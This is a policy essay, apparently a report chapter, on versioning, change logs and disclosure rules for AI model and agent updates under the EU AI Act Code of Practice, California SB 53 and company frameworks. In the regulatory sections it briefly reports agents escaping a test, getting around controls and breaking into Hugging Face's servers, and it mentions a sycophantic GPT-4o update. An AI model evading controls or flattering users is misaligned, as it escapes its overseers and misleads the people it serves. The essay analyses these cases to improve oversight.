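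Even a detailed evaluation can be hard to apply if it isn't linked to a specific model version. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't state which snapshot produced the results, so an auditor can't tell whether a later test uses the same model.

Anthropic came closest to a complete link. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model name will not change. A customer who trusts Anthropic can therefore connect much of the card to the model, but she can't check for herself that the served model matches. The score of zero out of nine reflects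 that demanding standard, and the providers still differ in how much they tell customers.

Stronger links are technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. An evaluator can record the hash and later request the same version. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the model's behaviour.

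Changelogs have a similar gap. Eight of the nine providers keep one, but most entries cover new models and prices. In their text, Abraham and Bucknall count four providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but their scoring code counts three. Only two flag changes relevant to safety. After the scorecard appeared, OpenAI published a partial counterexample, a change log that dates the addition of dots to the GPT-6 Astra card.

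A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, covered 13 model developers and hosts and found that none met its full standard for connecting an evaluation to a served system. It also tested some deployed systems and found that their behavior differed between services, between languages and over time. The researchers could not establish what caused these differences because they could not link the behavior to a specific version.

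### Why a version number can miss new tools and budgets

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes made after release into three layers. The model layer contains the weights, which a company can alter through further training or by storing them at lower precision. The system layer contains the instructions, safety filters, tools and budgets around the model, and the routing that determines which model handles a request. The surface layer is where users access the system, and the same model may behave differently in a chatbot and through the API.

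A model's version number normally identifies only the first layer, its weights. The booking agent's weights are the same whether or not the harness gives it an airline login, and whether the harness stops it after 30 steps or 500. Anthropic says on its versioning page that safety classifiers, routing and the method of choosing each output token can change while the model name stays the same. It expects only "minor differences" from these changes, which is plausible for routine maintenance, but a new tool or a much larger budget could make a larger difference.

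Claude Code is a documented example. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered its default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users then complained that the agent felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A bug introduced on 26 March made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write less, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

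The model names did not change, and customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected. Someone who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through the API before and after 4 March would have missed the change in Claude Code. Claude Code has its own version numbers, which Anthropic used to date its fixes, so a test report could identify the agent by giving both the model version and the harness version.

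The episode also shows that disclosure rules cannot make a company report a problem it has not found. Anthropic had told users about the lower effort setting within the product, so that change was not entirely silent. But it did not yet know about the bug on 26 March, and its internal tests initially failed to reproduce the problems users were reporting.

The scorecard largely leaves out system changes. Abraham and Bucknall's list of these changes includes tool access and budgets, but none of the 29 questions covers either. Six are about retiring old models. A provider could score highly while giving its agents new tools without notice.

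### Three triggers, applied to a new tool

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't clearly define what counts as one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark shift or a change in refusals beyond a threshold, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
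| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to tools, budgets, instructions, filters, routing or similar parts | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative but give no numbers. Choosing the thresholds would be difficult, and providers could tune their systems to pass a known set of prompts while behaviour changed on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving private ones to trusted outsiders.

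A release of the rebooking agent could keep the new model from the earlier example and add only the email and airline logins. In that example, the logins raise the success rate from 10% to 40%.

The component trigger applies because the agent has new tools. Whether the capability trigger applies depends on how the developer runs the benchmark. If the developer tests the model without the logins, the score stays at 10% and the trigger doesn't apply. If the developer tests the agent as customers will use it, the score rises by 30 points, which would exceed any reasonable threshold.

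The drift trigger has the same weakness, because prompts that don't call for the logins will get much the same answers as before. It also needs a carefully chosen measure of drift. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes from one version to the next. The types include answering, passing the request to a person and authorising an action. This measure counts a refusal that becomes an action but not a correct answer that becomes a wrong one, so the paper recommends scoring correctness separately.

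Agents add the complication that the same version can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose we record only whether the agent rebooks the passenger, and every run has the same independent chance of success. The old and new releases would then produce different outcomes on 42% of tasks:

$$0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.90 = 0.42.$$

Two runs of the new release, which succeeds 40% of the time, would differ from each other on 48% of tasks, since $2 \times 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.48$. A drift score of 42% could therefore look like ordinary randomness even though the success rate has quadrupled from 10% to 40%. Comparing success rates over repeated runs avoids this problem.

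So the trigger that a new tool most reliably sets off also has the mildest consequence, a log entry. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, which presents research by The Future Society, a policy organisation, instead recommends a comprehensive risk assessment whenever a provider adds a new feature. It gives the example of Mistral adding web search to its chatbot.

The Future Society studied 143 updates from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025 and judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. If each of those had required a comprehensive assessment, the five companies would have had to complete about 87 in 16 months, or roughly one per company per month.

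One compromise would be for a change in tools to trigger capability tests only for what the new tool might enable. For the rebooking agent, the developer would rerun the rebooking tasks and some attempts to misuse the logins, but not the biology tests.

None of the triggers neatly covers a tool that someone else adds, such as the cancellation tool on the airline's MCP server. To log the change, the agent's provider would have to monitor the lists of tools its agents receive.

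### What the scores can support

The scorecard measures what outsiders could verify, not safety or the quality of internal records. A provider might test every change thoroughly and publish none of the results. Meta's low score is especially hard to interpret because its API was partly closed to the public during the study.

One researcher did all the scoring, using more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores and whether similar cases were scored alike, but did not score the providers separately. This check would catch many factual mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two people would reach the same score, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. Cohere, for instance, is second by points but first by percentage, because it has no consumer chatbot and two questions don't apply to it.

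Outsiders could fill some of the gaps by testing the served models, but contracts may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall counted six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere does so explicitly. The other five have clauses against building competing products, and these clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking, though an academic tester might reasonably see them as no obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith tests by auditors and researchers, which would remove the doubt.

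### Why providers withhold details

Security is the strongest reason for providers to withhold some details. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) warns that a very detailed inventory of a system's parts can help attackers target it. A provider that explained exactly how it had changed a safety filter might show people how to get past it. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the name of a tested snapshot or the date an agent gained a browser, especially since users can see the browser themselves.

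Providers also need to make some changes quickly. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so agreeable that it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday, changed the system's instructions late on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Requiring a log entry within a few days would not have delayed the Sunday change, but requiring a full evaluation before any change to the instructions would have.

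By contrast, OpenAI did not announce the original update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, as it explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Several of the update's changes had looked beneficial when tested separately but may have caused the problem in combination. A provider's guess that a change is minor is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to disclose it. OpenAI promised to communicate even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models from then on, but that wording may not cover a new tool that leaves the model unchanged.

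Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the triggers they propose because of compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and lost flexibility. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that announcing every change would be impractical and counterproductive, since too much disclosure would overwhelm the people it is meant to help. A doctor treating an emergency has no time to read update notes, even if the hospital has them. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds that determine which changes to report and to whom.

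This is a good argument against sending every user a notice about every change, but a weaker one against keeping a complete public log. Software can read a log and alert a hospital's technical staff only when, say, an agent gains permission to write to patient records. Just two of the nine providers in the scorecard publish a changelog that software can read.

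## When a change requires a new report: European, Californian and company rules

Abraham and Bucknall's proposed triggers are not binding, but European and Californian law already requires developers of the most capable models to report some changes. The European rules are more detailed on tools and budgets. The AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe one way to comply in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025.

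The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed but must still comply with the Act.

### What a Model Report contains

A developer that has signed the Code must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the European market. In the core of the report, the developer justifies accepting the model's systemic risks and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

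The report must also describe the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, and how they differ from those of the developer's other models on the market. This comes close to requiring developers to report a change in reach, although a "high-level description" is enough. Samwald and colleagues list affordances and other sources of risk, including access to tools, other AI models, computing power and physical systems, the degree of human oversight, and the number of users.

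The chapter formally covers models, not the products built on them, but its glossary counts "versions with access to different tools" as versions of a model. The developer must describe the versions it sells and how their risks differ. Tests must also match the expected use, for example with an equivalent harness or equivalent tools. So hacking tests without browsing, like those OpenAI ran on ChatGPT agent, would not be enough by themselves for a product that browses.

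The developer must also explain how it elicited the model's abilities, compare scores across versions and test settings, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The regulator could therefore learn much more about a score than it could from most system cards. But the Code does not require the developer to run the old and new models each with both the old and the new access.

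### Which changes require an update

The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include a material change in the products that use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, and a material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances, including through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works, and it usually increases with a larger budget.

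On a strict reading, any material change in affordances is a ground for an update because it is on the list. On a looser reading, the change matters only if it weakens the justification the developer wrote, so a developer that had argued its model would be safe with any tools could add a browser without updating anything. The strict reading fits the text better, but under either reading the developer decides what is material.

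| Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| New model | Give the report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model is on the market |
| Deliberate change to a model on the market | Finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before launching the change |
| Other grounds, such as an incident | Update within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| No particular event | Update at least every six months for its most capable models |

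The six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. A further exception covers models that are "similarly safe" to one the developer has already assessed.

The AI Office may receive an update after the change has launched. The developer has five business days to send the update after approving it internally, and can take up to 15 more if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. A developer that delays must immediately send an interim report, which has to contain the justification but can omit the description of affordances.

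The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. A developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to list tools or budgets. Each updated report also needs a dated log of what changed and why, but the developer can leave this log out of the summary.

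For example, OpenAI opened Dots to individual subscribers in the European Economic Area on 2 December 2026. Dots are always-on agents with their own computers and access to a password manager. That looks like a material change in what Astra can use, even though the model is the same. If so, OpenAI should have finished an updated report before the launch. It may well have done so, but outsiders can't tell from the public documents.

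### Enforcement by late 2026

The duties for these developers have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office can now request information, demand access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to hold informal technical talks with developers before using these powers.

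According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report in *AI must remain under human direction*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their summer break-ins, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests.

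*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary, and to build the capacity to check what developers declare about themselves. Without such checks, the regulator might never tell a developer that it had wrongly judged a new tool immaterial.

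### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A system card can serve as the report.

The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The report does not have to cover tools, network access or budget. Unlike the European Model Report, it is public, except for redactions, which the developer must describe and justify where it can.

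SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts. This lets a company set a sensible threshold for its products, but two companies could make the same change, disagree on whether it was substantial, and both comply. From 2027 California's technology department will review three of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model", but "substantially modified" isn't among them.

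New York had no such rule in force at the start of December 2026, but its RAISE Act will require a transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

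### What the companies' own policies add

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives company policies legal force. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had broken it with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

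On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the European Code. OpenAI still bases its management of severe risks on the older Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version of that policy covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as a significant new feature, if the change means its earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. A new tool or harness can therefore fall under the policy even if the model is unchanged.

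Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the decision to reassess depends more on the model. After the first release, Google reassesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Open internet access would count as a new capability in the Singapore framework's sense of the word, which includes searching the web, but not if "capability" means the model's skill.

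Anthropic's 2025 policy was the most precise. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Adding a browser doesn't increase training compute, so only the six-month rule would have covered it. In February 2026 Anthropic moved to a policy based on risk reports every three to six months. With a schedule like this, nobody needs to decide whether a change is material, but a new tool could be in use for months before the next report. Anthropic has separately proposed that developers update their system cards when they "substantially modify" a model, but that phrase has the same ambiguity as the Californian rule.

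### Three changes under each rule

Suppose a developer makes one of three changes to an agent whose model is large enough for both laws.

| Change | European Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same tools | New Model Report | New transparency report |
| Same model, open internet access | Updated report if the change is material | New report if the developer's framework counts the change as a substantial modification |
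| Same model, tenfold budget | Updated report if the change is material | As above, but less likely |

A new model clearly requires a new report under both laws. Under the Code, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators or a public summary if the new model is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in affordances, such as riskier tools, that could foreseeably raise the risk.

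The Code and SB 53 treat open internet access differently. The Code names additional tools as a possible reason for an update. SB 53's wording suggests that they usually don't count, since it refers to a frontier model "in combination with other software" as if the software were separate. On that reading, connecting a model to a browser doesn't modify the model. But SB 53 also defines an AI model broadly, as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", so a company could reasonably include the tools in its own threshold.

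The companies' policies differ in the same way. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, open internet access would probably count as a significant change in deployment if the earlier tests had assumed a closed network. Under Google's policy, the answer would depend on whether the agent's new abilities count as the model's. Anthropic's next scheduled report should cover the change anyway if it affects the overall risk. A tenfold increase in the computing budget fits Google's wording better than adding a browser does, because more computing time often improves performance directly. OpenAI would have to judge whether its existing test results still applied with the larger budget.

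Whether a tenfold increase in the token budget is material depends a lot on the earlier tests. Suppose a developer raises the limit for customers' agents from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task. If the old report relied on tests at 10 million tokens with the same tools, its justification still covers the product. If the tests stopped at 1 million, the agent can now use ten times as many tokens as the developer tested. Since AISI found large gains from a tenfold budget in its network tests, it would be hard to call the increase immaterial in the second case without new tests.

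Whether internet access undermines the old justification also depends on what that justification relied on. If the developer had argued that the model was safe because it couldn't send data out, open access plainly undermines the argument. But a developer that had argued the model lacked the skill to cause serious harm could say that access makes little difference. Samwald and colleagues require developers to set measurable risk levels for the main dangers, but define these levels by capability, with propensities and risk estimates as optional additions. A new affordance can therefore force a new assessment without moving the model to a higher level. Something similar happened when dots inherited Astra's ratings.

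A large change in reach may also fall outside both laws because its potential harm is too small. The extra logins in the rebooking example matter to passengers and the airline, but they are hardly a systemic risk to the EU. Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither law was meant to produce a general record of what agents can newly do.

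### Models that stay inside the company

The duty to write a Model Report begins when a developer puts a model on the market, so the unreleased research model in the Hugging Face incident might never have needed one.

Other parts of the Code apply earlier. Signatories agree to assess models throughout their development, to continue developing them only if the risks are acceptable, and to report serious incidents at any stage. The deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days after the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach within about two days of discovering it, so it would have easily met this deadline, but the deadline would not have addressed the earlier warning signs.

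Whether the AI Act covers these cases is disputed. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's powers. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but it is harder to justify once an agent has taken over another company's servers, because that company suffers the same harm whether or not the model was for sale.

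The Code provides a partial workaround because an incident involving a model "or a similar model" can require an update to that model's report. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did put on the market, was also involved in the incident, so the AI Office could learn about the research model through the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. This would not work for an internal model far more capable than anything its developer sold.

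SB 53 covers internal use more directly, but mostly through reports that are not public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Less than seven weeks passed between OpenAI's agents first getting online and the break-in at Hugging Face, so a quarterly summary could have arrived after the break-in. New York's law will also require developers to manage risks from internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

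California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the Hugging Face breach might not qualify. It caused no known deaths or injuries and no reported damage close to $1 billion. It would therefore qualify only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents certainly got around controls, but it is much less clear whether exploiting a flaw in a package store counts as deception.

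### Matching outside access to the size of an update

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, partly because the European Code requires "adequate" access but gives little detail about what each situation calls for.

| Level | What evaluators can examine | When it might suit |
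|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's outputs, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some internal data, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | The full model, including the option to fine-tune it, with comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

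More access helps evaluators find abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. They also need enough time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of systemic risk.

The suggested levels depend mainly on how much the model's capabilities have improved. An existing model that gained open internet access and a user's logins could easily count as a "minor update" and get AL1, even if its reach had grown more than that of a new model with the old tools. Charnock and colleagues allow for more access when a release decision depends on the evaluation, which could cover some of these cases.

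Evaluating a bigger change in reach also requires a different kind of access, which AL3 wouldn't automatically provide. An evaluator with complete access to Astra's weights still couldn't tell whether a dot can use one account to get into another. To test this, she would need the real harness, the customers' budgets and some dummy accounts. Charnock and colleagues want developers to share deployment settings, among other information, so their scheme could accommodate this. But the size of an update would then have two measures, the improvement in the model and the change in access, and a small value on the first shouldn't cancel out a large value on the second.

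### The burden of frequent reports

Developers can object that rules covering every new tool would take a lot of time. OpenAI made four rounds of changes to dots in about nine weeks, counting the launch. If each round had needed a separate evaluation of 20 working days, completing them one after another would have taken 16 weeks. Outside evaluations add work because staff have to arrange secure access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards and a dedicated contact person, which would help with the negotiations but not with the tests.

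Regulators have limited time too. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to Soares. A full report on every plugin would probably make it harder for staff to notice the few that mattered.

The thresholds in the Code are meant to prevent this. A developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an assessment that still apply, and can cover several models in one report if their assessments depend on one another. Between full assessments, it has to run lighter tests, often automated, at points it chooses, such as when a model gains new affordances, more inference compute or more users. A worrying result can lead to a fuller assessment.

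For dots, this could mean a few days of tests on the password manager when OpenAI adds it, covering the accounts it opens up and attempts to misuse them. The biology results could stay as they were unless there was reason to think the new access affected them. The weak point is that Samwald and colleagues let developers choose which kinds of change trigger the lighter tests. A developer could choose only training compute and the passage of time, and then a new login or a tenfold budget would trigger no test at launch.
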